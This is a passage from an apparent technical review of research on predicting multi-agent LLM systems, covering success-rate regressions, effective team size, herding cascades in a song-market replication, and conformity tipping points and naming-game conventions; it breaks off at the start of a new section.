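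### What the equation needs to know

The equation is a regression, which predicts a configuration's success rate P by adding up weighted inputs:

P = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₉x₁₉

Each x is an input or a combination of inputs, such as the number of tools multiplied by the extra work that coordination causes. The weights b are the values that best fit the known results. A developer can learn some of the inputs much earlier than others:

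| Input | When a developer can know it |
|---|---|
| The model's score on a general capability index, the number of tools, the number of agents | Before running anything |
| A single agent's success rate on the task | After running one agent |
| Extra turns, messages per turn, overlap between agents' work, error amplification, efficiency | After running the team |

The inputs in the last row are a problem for forecasting. Efficiency, for example, is the team's success rate divided by its relative number of turns, so a developer would need to know the success rate before predicting it. Kim and colleagues avoid this by using one fixed set of values for each design. Every centralised team is assumed to need 285% more turns than a single agent, whatever its task. A developer can look these values up in advance, but they are the same for a well-built centralised team and a bad one, and anyone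 with a sixth design would have to run it first.

These measurements also add little predictive power. The full equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, compared with 0.360 for a version that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents.

### Poor at levels, better at rankings

Cross-validation tests an equation on results that were not used to fit it. Kim and colleagues divided the configurations into five groups, fitted the weights on four and predicted the fifth, then repeated this for each group. The equation's R² was 0.373, so it leaves 62.7% of the variation in success rates unexplained. Its typical error is only about 21% smaller than the error from always guessing the overall average.

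Yet the paper also reports that the equation picks the best design in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. Both results can be true because picking the best design only requires ranking the designs correctly. If the equation predicts 60%, 50% and 40% for three designs that achieve 35%, 25% and 15%, every forecast is 25 points too high, but the equation still picks the best design.

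The 87% applies to new configurations on the benchmarks used to fit the equation. The first version of the paper also claimed an R² of 0.89 when the researchers left out a whole benchmark and predicted its results from the others. The revision drops that claim and says that success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task are hard to predict. It keeps the 87% figure, although the equation has changed.

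A test on three newer models gives less reason for confidence. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash have the same score on the capability index, so the equation made the same forecasts for all three on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid team would do best, with a success rate of 56%. The hybrid teams achieved 39% to 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team did best with every model. The average error over all 15 forecasts was 7.7 percentage points. The results were so close together that guessing 42% for every one would have given an average error of only 4.6 points, although nobody could have known to choose 42% beforehand.

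For now, the equation is more useful for narrowing down designs for a familiar kind of task than for reliably predicting a success rate. Running a single agent first takes little compute and shows how much a team could improve on its result.

### What a central checker prevents

Kim and colleagues also measured error amplification, which compares the errors in a team's recorded working with those of a single agent. The amplification factor was 17.2 for independent teams, whose members never check one another, and 4.4 for centralised teams, whose coordinator reviews each contribution before using it. Decentralised teams had a factor of 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1.

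The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent teams on 63.0% and centralised teams on 53.7%. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as the single agent, so the figures above don't mean that they failed 17 times as often. On average, the central checker brought the team's failure rate back to roughly that of one agent working alone.

The first version also found that error amplification hurt performance more on tasks with many tools, but this effect is no longer statistically significant in the revised regression (p = 0.33). There is still a reasonable case for a checker, but the size of its benefit depends heavily on whether one counts mistakes along the way or failed tasks.

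### How many independent opinions a team has

A developer who has chosen a design must still decide how many agents to use. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) offers a formula for this. The Ringelmann effect is the finding that people each contribute less as their group grows. The formula applies to teams whose members all have the same role and answer the same question. If ten agents always give the same answer, they provide no more information than one agent would.

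The formula estimates the effective team size, which is the number of fully independent agents that would provide the same variety of answers:

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

N is the actual number of agents. The parameter c sets how strongly their answers correlate, and β sets how quickly that correlation falls as the team grows. If β is zero, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If β is one or more, the effective size grows in proportion to N.

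To estimate the parameters, a developer runs teams of two, three and five agents on a sample of questions, measures the variety of their answers, and finds the values of c and β that fit best. Two team sizes are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a team of two has an effective size of 1.6 and a team of five has one of 2.8. The correlation at each size is

ρ = (N / N_eff − 1) / (N − 1)

which gives 0.25 for two agents and 0.1964 for five. Because the formula assumes that ρ = cN^(−β), β is ln(0.25/0.1964) / ln(5/2), or about 0.263, and c is 0.25 × 2^0.263, or about 0.300. For 30 agents the formula then predicts

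N_eff = 30 / (1 + 0.300 × 29 × 30^(−0.263)) ≈ 6.6

If the team of five had an effective size of 2.5 instead of 2.8, the correlation would be 0.25 at both sizes and β would be zero. The forecast for 30 agents would drop to 3.6, and no team, however large, could have an effective size above 4. Because a small error in the pilot can nearly halve the forecast, the pilot needs a large sample of questions.

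Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the method by fitting its parameters on teams of up to five agents and predicting the results for teams of seven to 30. The mean error was between 5% and 12% for three families of small open models, compared with more than 30% for an ordinary power law. A simpler formula with β fixed at zero was nearly as accurate for two of the families, with mean errors of 14.1% rather than 11.9% and 6.6% rather than 5.8%. The parameter β matters mainly when agents can give many different answers and do not debate.

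Debate sharply reduced the variety. On difficult arithmetic problems, the fitted curve for 30 copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B gives an effective size of about 4.7 when the copies never see one another's answers and 1.8 after they debate. Debate raised accuracy by 16.4 percentage points from about 10%, but agents that only reconsidered their own answers gained 18.2 points. Mixing models from three families preserved more variety in debating teams, lowering c from 0.57 to 0.35, which raised the ceiling from about 1.8 to 2.9.

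Effective size measures how varied the agents' answers are, not how accurate they are, so 30 agents with 30 different wrong answers would have an effective size of 30. Most of the evidence comes from small models. The few stronger models tested agreed even more, with c between 0.86 and 1, so a large team built from copies of a current leading model may have an effective size of little more than one.

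### The same team, run again

An accurate forecast of average performance can still mislead someone who needs a particular task done. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a single agent and teams of three, five and seven agents several times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they let larger teams use more tokens. They measured consistency as the share of tasks a system solved in every run, out of those it solved at least once.

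| System (GPT-5-mini) | Average success | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 29.6% | 42% |
| 3 agents | 34.1% | 46% |
| 5 agents | 34.8% | 36% |
| 7 agents | 31.5% | 46% |

Consistency was below half for every system, and with the weaker GPT-5-nano it was between 5% and 11%.

An average can't show this because it doesn't record which tasks were solved. The single agent solved about 26 tasks in a typical run. Over three runs, it solved 38 different tasks at least once, but only about 16 of them every time. The other ten or so successes in each run came from the 22 tasks it solved only some of the time. The team of five solved about 31 tasks per run, which looks like an improvement, but it solved only about 17 in every run.

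The comparison is slightly unfair to the team of five, which ran five times while other systems ran as few as three. A task with an 80% chance of success has a 51% chance of passing three runs in a row and a 33% chance of passing five. We can't tell from the consistency figures whether five agents are less reliable than three, but the extra testers and approvers did not eliminate inconsistent results.

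Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents accept the earlier ones' view of the task, so a tester approves a solution based on the same misunderstanding. That may well happen in teams, but it doesn't explain why the single agent was just as inconsistent. Much of the variation probably comes from the model itself, as Rabanser and colleagues found with agents working alone.

### Agents that nobody organised

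Much of this forecasting depends on someone having designed the team. A city's booking agents serve different customers and share no task, so they have no team success rate to predict, and nobody has given them one of the five designs. Like the independent team, they have no coordinator to check their work. But they act on messages from others, while agents in the independent team never exchange messages. The factor of 17.2 is therefore a poor guide to how far the booking agents' errors would spread.

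Correlation does carry over, because agents built on the same model tend to give the same answers even before they have any contact. A tester can measure this correlation with an independent baseline, in which the agents decide without seeing one another's choices. Under the formula, 10,000 agents with the earlier example's correlation of 0.01 are equivalent to about 99 independent ones.

The fitted values of c and β are less likely to carry over to an open population. They come from teams of at most 30 agents, in most of which every member could see every other member's answer. In an open population, agents interact with only some of the others, join and leave, and have different goals. A small pilot of such a population requires choosing which agents to include and which of them interact, and those choices may determine the result.

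Repeated runs are still useful where a tester can copy the agents and their starting conditions. They show which tasks a small team solves reliably. In a large population where agents respond to one another's choices, repeated runs can also show whether chance differences stay small or lead the whole population to a different outcome.

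## Measuring unpredictability by running the same population many times

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a way to rerun a population's history. The three sociologists wanted to know why experts so rarely predict which songs will become hits. They suspected that listeners copy one another, so a song with a lucky start keeps gaining popularity. To test this, they built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

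The researchers ran nine copies of the site and assigned each visitor to one at random. In eight copies, the influence worlds, visitors could see how many times earlier visitors to the same copy had downloaded each song. The ninth, which showed no counts, was the baseline. Every song started with zero downloads in every copy. Since random assignment made the groups alike, any large difference between the eight worlds had to come from early accidents and people's reactions to them.

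The researchers ran this experiment twice. The first time, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. The second time, the influence worlds listed the most downloaded songs first, which made popularity harder to ignore. The eight worlds produced different results both times. The songs that did best in the independent world never did very badly elsewhere, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

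*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) later calculated how much knowing people's independent tastes would improve forecasts of the songs' market shares. In the second experiment, this knowledge reduced the forecast error by only 16%, compared with assuming that all 48 songs would do equally well. In a third experiment, with an older and more international group, it reduced the error by 38%. In both cases, knowing which songs had succeeded in the other experiment's influence worlds was almost useless.

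### Turning different histories into a number

Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability by comparing every pair of influence worlds. A song's market share is its fraction of all the downloads in its world. The song's unpredictability, u, is the average gap between its shares in two worlds, and the overall measure, U, is the average of u over all the songs:

uᵢ = average of |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)| over all pairs of worlds j and k

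U = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₄₈) / 48

Here pⱼ(i) is song i's market share in world j. Suppose a song has shares of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 in three worlds. The gaps between pairs of worlds are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so their average, u, is about 0.33. With eight worlds there are 28 pairs to average.

U measures variation between runs and also limits how accurate a forecast can be. A forecaster who can't know which accidents will happen must give one figure for all the worlds. For the song above, the best figure is 0.5, which misses by 0, 0.2 and 0.3, an average of about 0.17, or half of u. No single figure can do better, because a forecast can only be close to two worlds if they are close to each other. So any forecast made before the start must have an average error per song of at least U/2.

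Two groups of people who never see each other's choices will also differ slightly, just as two opinion polls do. To measure this difference, the researchers split the independent world at random into two halves, calculated U for the halves, and averaged the result over 1,000 splits. They gave the independent world about 1,400 visitors, twice as many as each influence world, so that each half would be about the same size as an influence world.

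### Language models in place of listeners

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the experiment for 13 language models. They used a music generator to create 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned from its training which ones were popular, and showed the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite kinds of music. The agent saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

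For each model, the researchers ran one independent world of 1,440 agents and sixteen influence worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 12,960 agents. In eight of the influence worlds, agents saw the titles in random order with the counts beside them (weak influence). In the other eight, agents also saw the counts, but the most recommended titles came first (strong influence). Each agent only answered two prompts and used no tools, so these agents were much simpler than systems that book tables or write code.

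Hashemi and colleagues also measured how far each influence world moved from the independent baseline. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = Σ p(i) ln[p(i) / q(i)]

where p(i) is song i's share in the influence world, q(i) is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all the songs. D is zero when the two sets of shares match.

Divergence (D) can occur without unpredictability (U). Suppose there are only two songs, and each gets half the recommendations when agents choose alone. If the first song gets 90% in all eight influence worlds, D is 0.37 in every world but U is zero. Influence has distorted the result, but a developer could foresee the distortion after one or two trial runs. If the first song gets 90% in four worlds and 10% in the other four, D is still 0.37 but U is 0.46, and the developer can't predict which song will win next time, however many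 trial runs they do.

### From near zero to most of the maximum

When agents chose alone, U was close to zero for every model. It averaged 0.0029 for the eight non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through the question in writing. Strong influence raised that average tenfold, to 0.029.

These numbers look small because they are averages over 48 songs. The highest possible value is 2/48, or about 0.042, which would occur only if all the recommendations in each world went to a single song, and that song was different in every world. Multiplying U by 24, half the number of songs, gives the share of recommendations that would have to switch songs to make one world's results match another's. For the non-reasoning models, that share was about 7% without influence and 70% under strong influence.

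Making each agent less random didn't reduce unpredictability. When Hashemi and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, the non-reasoning models' U under strong influence rose slightly, to 0.031. The later agents amplified even a little chance in the early choices.

The non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as the people in Music Lab under both weak and strong influence. The five reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average. All 13 models exceeded the human figure under weak influence, but Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly below it under strong influence. The gap was larger for divergence, where the models averaged about nine times the human value under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

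More capable models amplified chance less. Hashemi and colleagues divided each model's U under influence by its U without influence, and compared this ratio with the model's score on a general capability index. The rank correlation was −0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak influence, where −1 would mean that the ratio fell with every step up in capability. But the top three models on the index are all reasoning models, so a sample of 13 is too small to separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning. The sample also includes no recent flagship model such as GPT-6 Astra.

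### The first thirty agents

In many worlds, the earliest agents largely settled the outcome. Hashemi and colleagues compared the songs' market shares among the first 30 agents in each world with their shares among everyone who came later. The table shows this correlation under strong influence, next to the correlation between a song's share under influence and its share in the independent world:

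| Population | Independent share and share under influence | First 30 and later agents |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.149 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |

With Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, the first 4% of agents determined almost the whole pattern. A forecast would have been nearly useless before the start but excellent after 30 agents. For such a population, watching the first agents closely makes more sense than studying the songs.

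By contrast, the later choices of people under weak influence had a correlation of only 0.316 with those of the first 30 visitors, while the songs' shares had a correlation of 0.740 with those in the independent world. Part of this contrast may come from the small number of early human choices, since 30 visitors made about 35 downloads in total, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations.

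### When a cascade corrects itself

A cascade is a run of choices in which each person or agent follows earlier ones, so that an early accident shapes the final result. But an accidental lead need not last. According to *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), an inferior option can stay ahead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its share of the choices so far.

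Suppose 15% of people would choose option A over option B if left alone, but by chance 95% of the first group choose A. If the next people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of them will choose A. Once A's overall share has fallen to 75%, only 45% of newcomers will choose it. The lead keeps shrinking until B is ahead. For A to keep its lead, newcomers would have to follow the crowd almost completely.

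Van de Rijt looked for this pattern in Music Lab by splitting each influence world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and comparing both with the ranking in the independent world. The later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of the 16 worlds. Hashemi and colleagues calculated that the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the first experiment and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the second. One likely reason is that early visitors had no guidance through 48 unknown songs and missed many of the best ones. Later visitors tried whatever was popular, which tended to be good.

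This complicates the original interpretation of Music Lab. Salganik and colleagues called the unpredictability "inherent", meaning that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not remove it, and they noted that U had levelled off before the experiments ended. Van de Rijt thinks the rankings were still converging on quality. Both can be right, because U is calculated from every download since the start, so chance differences in early downloads still affect it after later listeners stop repeating them.

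The language models showed no such consistent recovery. Later recommendations moved towards the independent ranking in some worlds and away from it in others, and under strong influence the changes averaged close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the models' cascades generally didn't correct themselves within 720 agents, though they might in a longer run.

That conclusion is most worrying for models like Gemma 3 4B, whose results had little to do with the songs' appeal and so had plenty of room to improve. It is less worrying for GPT-5, whose results were already fairly close to the independent ones. Even independent choices would not give a perfect correlation in this test, because each half contains a limited number of them. For Music Lab, van de Rijt put the practical ceiling on the correlation between 0.75 and 0.83. A population that starts near its ceiling can't improve much,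 so a lack of improvement doesn't show that it is stuck.

### How far the human comparison holds

The people and the agents did rather different tasks. The people heard recordings and decided whether to take a free song for themselves, while the agents read lyrics and decided whether to recommend a song to others. People could play as many songs as they liked. They played nearly four on average, so Hashemi and colleagues gave each agent four choices, but the median person played only one.

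When agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, average U under strong influence fell from 0.024 to 0.020 across the 13 models, and average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Unpredictability also seemed lower in the third Music Lab experiment, where people in the influence worlds played about seven songs each, though that experiment had only two such worlds. Agents that look at more songs are more likely to find a good one that nobody has recommended yet.

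People also tended to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most of the models barely did. Some of the human response to strong influence may therefore have been a response to position. If so, people are less susceptible to popularity than the comparison suggests, and the gap between them and the models is larger. Hashemi and colleagues suggest a future test that lists the least popular songs first, which would separate the two effects.

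These problems affect the comparison with people much more than the comparison between worlds of the same model, where the songs, personas and task were the same. There is therefore strong evidence that a running count can make a repeatable population unrepeatable. It is less certain whether models are worse than people in this respect, and Hashemi and colleagues say that finding out would require a matched experiment with people.

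### Running the test before release

A developer could adapt this test to the booking agents. If the agents will see how many reservations each of 48 restaurants has taken for Friday night, the developer could run the same agents in one world without the counts and in several worlds with them. Hashemi and colleagues' full design needs about 26,000 prompts per model, which costs little compared with a failed launch.

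If U stays low when the agents see the counts, one trial evening is a fair guide to the next. If it is high, the developer should not trust any forecast of which restaurants will fill up, even one based on a realistic trial. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) illustrates how misleading a single run can be. In 50 runs of a simulated market with Claude Sonnet 4.6, one provider's final share ranged from 7% to 81%. These were not strict replicate worlds, since the runs covered five sets of conditions and ten histories of random incidents, and the provider's share depended heavily on when it had its first critical incident. Still, a single run could have shown the provider with either a small share or most of the market.

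The developer could also compare designs, for example by hiding the counts or making each agent consider more restaurants. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) compared two ways of ranking ten science stories in an experiment with 1,621 people. In some worlds the site ranked the stories by total recommendations, and in others by the share of readers who recommended them, which is a rough estimate of quality. Readers could see each story's popularity in both. Ranking by estimated quality made the results significantly more predictable.

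The design probably exaggerates this benefit. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated quality from the pooled data of all their worlds, so at any moment every quality-ranked world showed the stories in the same order. This alone would make the worlds more alike. A live booking service would have to estimate quality from its own history alone, and its early estimates could depend on chance as much as its early counts do.

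Finding small differences between designs takes many worlds. Abeliuk and colleagues ran four worlds per design and estimated that they would need 16 to confirm one of their smaller differences and 50 to confirm another. In Music Lab, ranking the songs by popularity raised U by about 50%, but even with eight worlds per design the increase was not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06). Extra worlds are much easier to run with agents than with people. The developer should keep the number of options the same throughout, because U's maximum depends on it. With ten stories the maximum is 0.2, nearly five times the maximum with 48 songs.

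### What the copies leave out

Each of Hashemi and colleagues' worlds contained copies of a single model, but a city's booking agents will run on several. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) describes games in which agents built on different models had to agree on a name, with no correct answer. The stronger model's choice prevailed. A mixed population might therefore be easier to predict than a uniform one if the developer knew which model had the most influence, but the paper leaves open whether anyone can measure that influence before the system runs.

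The result may also depend on prompt details that stay the same in every replicate world. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), researchers changed the personas of agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide each round whether to cooperate. For three families of models, the change had a larger effect when the opponent was another language model than when it was a fixed opponent. For a fourth family, the effect was smaller. A developer would need to vary the personas and instructions as well as repeat the runs, because a low U might hold only for one wording.

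The agents in the song experiment each acted only once, couldn't talk to one another, and gained nothing by agreeing or choosing well. Booking agents, by contrast, might negotiate, remember which restaurants were unreliable, and return the next evening. Hashemi and colleagues expect that social pressure and incentives could make cascades worse, although discussion might also help agents notice that a popular choice is bad. Their experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

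Every world also began with all the counts at zero, whereas a new booking agent joins a market where some restaurants are already popular. A developer could start each copy from the current counts, but the results would apply only to that starting point. Simulating many starting points soon takes a lot of computation, which is one reason to try to calculate, from a single agent's tendency to conform, how large a lead an option needs before the rest of the population follows.

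## Calculating a population's tipping point from one agent's responses

Running many copies of a population to learn whether it will follow an early lead takes a lot of compute. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tried to calculate this from a single agent's responses. They showed the agent how a group had divided between two opinions and recorded how often it picked each one. From those responses they calculated where a whole population of such agents would settle and how hard someone would have to push to move it. They then ran populations of 50 agents to check these calculations.

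### One agent's response to a group

In these experiments, the agent receives a prompt listing all the other agents, each with the opinion it supports, and chooses which opinion to support. The agents' names are random strings, listed in random order. The agent has no memory, doesn't see its own previous opinion, and gains nothing by agreeing with anyone.

De Marzo and colleagues describe the group's split with one number:

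m = (N_A − N_B) / N

Here N_A and N_B are the numbers of agents supporting opinions A and B, and N is the total. If everyone supports A, m is 1. If the group is evenly divided, m is 0, and if everyone supports B, m is −1. The chance that the agent picks A is then close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh β(m + h)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The parameter β measures conformity, which is how sharply the agent responds to the majority. At β = 0 the agent ignores the group and picks at random. The parameter h measures bias, and a positive h favours A. An agent with h = 0.2 is undecided when m is −0.2, so a 60% majority for B cancels its preference for A.

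For example, if β is 2 and one member of a group of 50 switches from B to A, the odds that the next agent picks A rise by about 17%. That agent's choice then influences the following agent's.

The same formula describes the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet. Each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others, as a conforming agent does, while an outside field pulls them all in one direction, as a bias does. De Marzo and colleagues could therefore use results that physicists had already worked out.

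### How a population gets stuck

Suppose a city's booking agents can use either of two reservation services, A and B. At each step, one agent chosen at random looks at what all the others use and chooses again. It counts as +1 if it picks A and −1 if it picks B, so its expected value is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The population stops drifting when this matches the current split:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

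Put in terms of shares, the test is the one van de Rijt applied to lucky leads: A gains ground whenever the next agent's chance of picking A is higher than A's current share. The table shows that chance for agents with β = 2 and two different levels of bias towards A:

| Current share using A | Chance of picking A, h = 0.2 | Chance of picking A, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 11.9% |
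| 20% | 16.8% | 23.1% |
| 30% | 31.0% | 40.1% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.9% |

With h = 0.3, the chance that an agent picks A is higher than A's share until nearly everyone uses A, so A wins from any starting point. With h = 0.2, A also wins from an even start. But if only 10% of the agents use A, the next agent picks it 8.3% of the time, and A's share falls until it settles at about 6%, even though every agent in the city would choose A if the others were evenly divided.

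This collective state is metastable, meaning it persists for a long time even though the agents' own leanings favour another. A takes over if its starting share is above a threshold of about 28%. Otherwise, the population stays with B. A finite population could still eventually escape if an unlikely run of choices carried it back across the threshold, but such runs become rarer as the population grows.

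A population can get stuck only if its bias is below a critical value, which depends on β. At the critical value, the dividing line and the stuck state merge into one point. There the S-shaped curve just touches the line on which the chance of picking A equals A's share, so the two have the same slope. In terms of m, that condition is β(1 − m²) = 1. Solving it for m and substituting the result into the equation above gives

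h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2 this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27, which is why a bias of 0.2 permits a metastable state and a bias of 0.3 does not. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line and can cross it only once, so no metastable state exists at any bias.

When conformity is stronger, a population can get stuck even if its agents have much stronger preferences. At β = 3, the critical bias is 0.43. An agent with a bias of 0.4 would pick A 92% of the time in an evenly divided group, yet a population of such agents could still get stuck on B.

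### Testing the calculation

De Marzo and colleagues measured the response curves of nine models for 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as globalism and nationalism, but six were trivial, such as cats and dogs. The tanh formula fitted the curves well for almost every combination of model and opinion pair.

The theory has to explain why a population's starting split sometimes affects where it ends up. Agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When they started evenly split, all 25 runs moved towards self-identification. When 70% started on biological sex, some runs ended on one side and some on the other. When 90% did, virtually all stayed there. Gemma agents always moved to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever the starting split. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a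 smaller model, never got stuck on the gender question.

More than 60% of Gemma 3 27B's opinion pairs fell in the metastable region, where the bias is below the critical value, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. These figures depend on which pairs the researchers chose, so they don't measure how often populations would get stuck in practice. De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" to mean only that a group is stuck on the opinion its members lean against, which would be an improvement if the members' leaning is harmful.

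To check the boundary, the researchers picked 20 pairs at random for each model and ran ten populations per pair, starting with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavoured. Populations below the boundary tended to stay there, and those above it returned to the favoured opinion. The researchers show this result in a diagram and give no error rate, but the division is clear.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, describe similar agreement in their own experiment as expected when agents act only on what the prompt shows them. Simulating a population of agents without memory amounts to repeating the same prompt, so an accurate response curve has to predict the population's behavior, apart from chance. The test still shows that two numbers describe the curve well enough, and that 50 agents are enough for an equation meant for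 very large populations.

Across five wordings of the prompt, the curve kept its shape, but β and h sometimes changed enough to move a pair across the boundary. A forecast for a pair near the boundary may therefore hold for only one wording. Changing the temperature made little difference.

Group size matters too. When De Marzo and colleagues varied it from 20 to 500, conformity stayed the same or rose slightly while bias tended to shrink, so larger groups should get stuck at least as easily. But Baumann and Starnini cite earlier experiments by members of De Marzo's team in which agents followed a majority less strongly as the group grew. Until someone explains the difference, a developer should measure the response at the size of group the agents will work in.

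The evidence on capability is also mixed. Larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones in the same family, though the effect was pronounced in only one of three families. Hashemi and colleagues found the opposite in their song market, where more capable models amplified chance less. The difference in tasks may explain this, since an agent that can read a song's lyrics has something to judge besides its popularity, while De Marzo's agents saw only two labels and a list. De Marzo and colleagues also ran all their models with little or no reasoning before answering, so their figures may be a poor guide to models that reason first.

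### Tipping points and hysteresis

The same theory predicts how many determined agents it takes to move a population. De Marzo and colleagues added "stubborn" agents, which support one opinion whatever the others do. If there are z stubborn agents for every ordinary one, the split that an ordinary agent sees is

m_total = (m + zs) / (1 + z)

where s is 1 if the stubborn agents support A and −1 if they support B. Replacing m with m_total inside the tanh gives a new equation for where the ordinary agents settle. The tipping point is the value of z at which their current state disappears from its solutions.

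In the booking example, β = 2, h = 0.2 and nearly all of the 50 ordinary agents use service A. By this formula, it takes about 20 stubborn agents to move them to B. If the stubborn agents leave, the population stays on B, because that state can sustain itself. Moving it back takes only about two stubborn agents that use A, since the ordinary agents lean toward A.

The two thresholds differ, so the city's state depends on its past as well as its present. With no stubborn agents, the same agents with the same instructions can end up with 99% using A or 94% using B. Physicists call this hysteresis, and iron shows it when it stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. The booking agents have no memory, but the choices on display reflect what happened earlier.

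A forecaster who understands the agents perfectly can still only narrow the outcome to two possibilities, and must know the starting point to decide between them. The equation shows developers which starting points to worry about, because repeated runs should agree if they start far from the dividing line and diverge if they start close to it.

In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents moved 50 Gemma agents to the opposite side of the gender question, and the group stayed there after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect, as the theory predicts for a pair outside the metastable region.

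The researchers then gradually changed the number of stubborn agents, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back, and noted when the majority of ordinary agents flipped. On average, the flips came close to the predicted tipping points across all the models, though results for individual pairs fell above and below them. For some pairs, a stubborn minority of less than 10% was enough to flip the majority. The test could not check tipping points requiring more than 30 stubborn agents.

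Those percentages count each agent once. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the split they see, so a small group could have the effect of a larger one if it posts more than its share or if a platform's algorithm promotes it.

### Conventions that emerge without a plan

De Marzo's agents see the whole group, but in many real settings an agent knows only what happened in its own recent interactions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied such agents with the naming game, a standard model of how people come to share a word for something.

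In each round, two randomly selected agents each choose a name, which in these experiments was a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The prompt doesn't mention a wider population, so agents have no reason to aim for general agreement.

With all four models tested, groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters still settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

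The letter a population settled on was partly predictable, but not from an agent's first choice. All 40 populations of agents running on Llama 3.1 70B settled on M over Q, but when these agents chose between the two letters with no history, they picked M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with an even chance.

The cause was a difference in how agents reacted to experience. An agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match its partner both times, returned to M 85% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Testing one agent with various histories revealed this asymmetry, which a test of first choices could not have done.

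Both studies suggest that it is enough to test how one agent responds to the social situations it will meet. An agent questioned outside those situations can appear neutral, or can show a clear preference that a population of its copies will abandon. The test has to cover many situations, however. An agent that remembers five encounters can have 4⁵, or 1,024, different full histories if there are two options, and ten billion if there are ten.

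Ashery and colleagues also measured how many committed agents it took to overturn an established letter. They call the letter that a population tends to choose the strong convention and the other one the weak convention:

| Model | Population | To overturn the strong convention | To overturn the weak convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
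| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weak convention without any push. Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%, but no single figure would be useful for these models. The percentages are rough because the populations were small and the researchers ran each test only three to ten times, but the differences between models are too large to be explained by this imprecision.

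Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that models may have read about the naming game during training, in which case their agreement would only reproduce published results. Ashery and colleagues had already found biased agreement with reworded prompts and with random strings in place of letters. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), they add that the strength and direction of the collective bias vary between models, which memorisation would not easily explain.

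The dispute matters more for claims about how societies form than for forecasting. If agents coordinate because they recognise a famous game, a direct measurement of their responses will include that effect. But they may respond differently in a task they don't recognise, so a developer should measure them on the task they will actually do.

### When agents see only their own contacts

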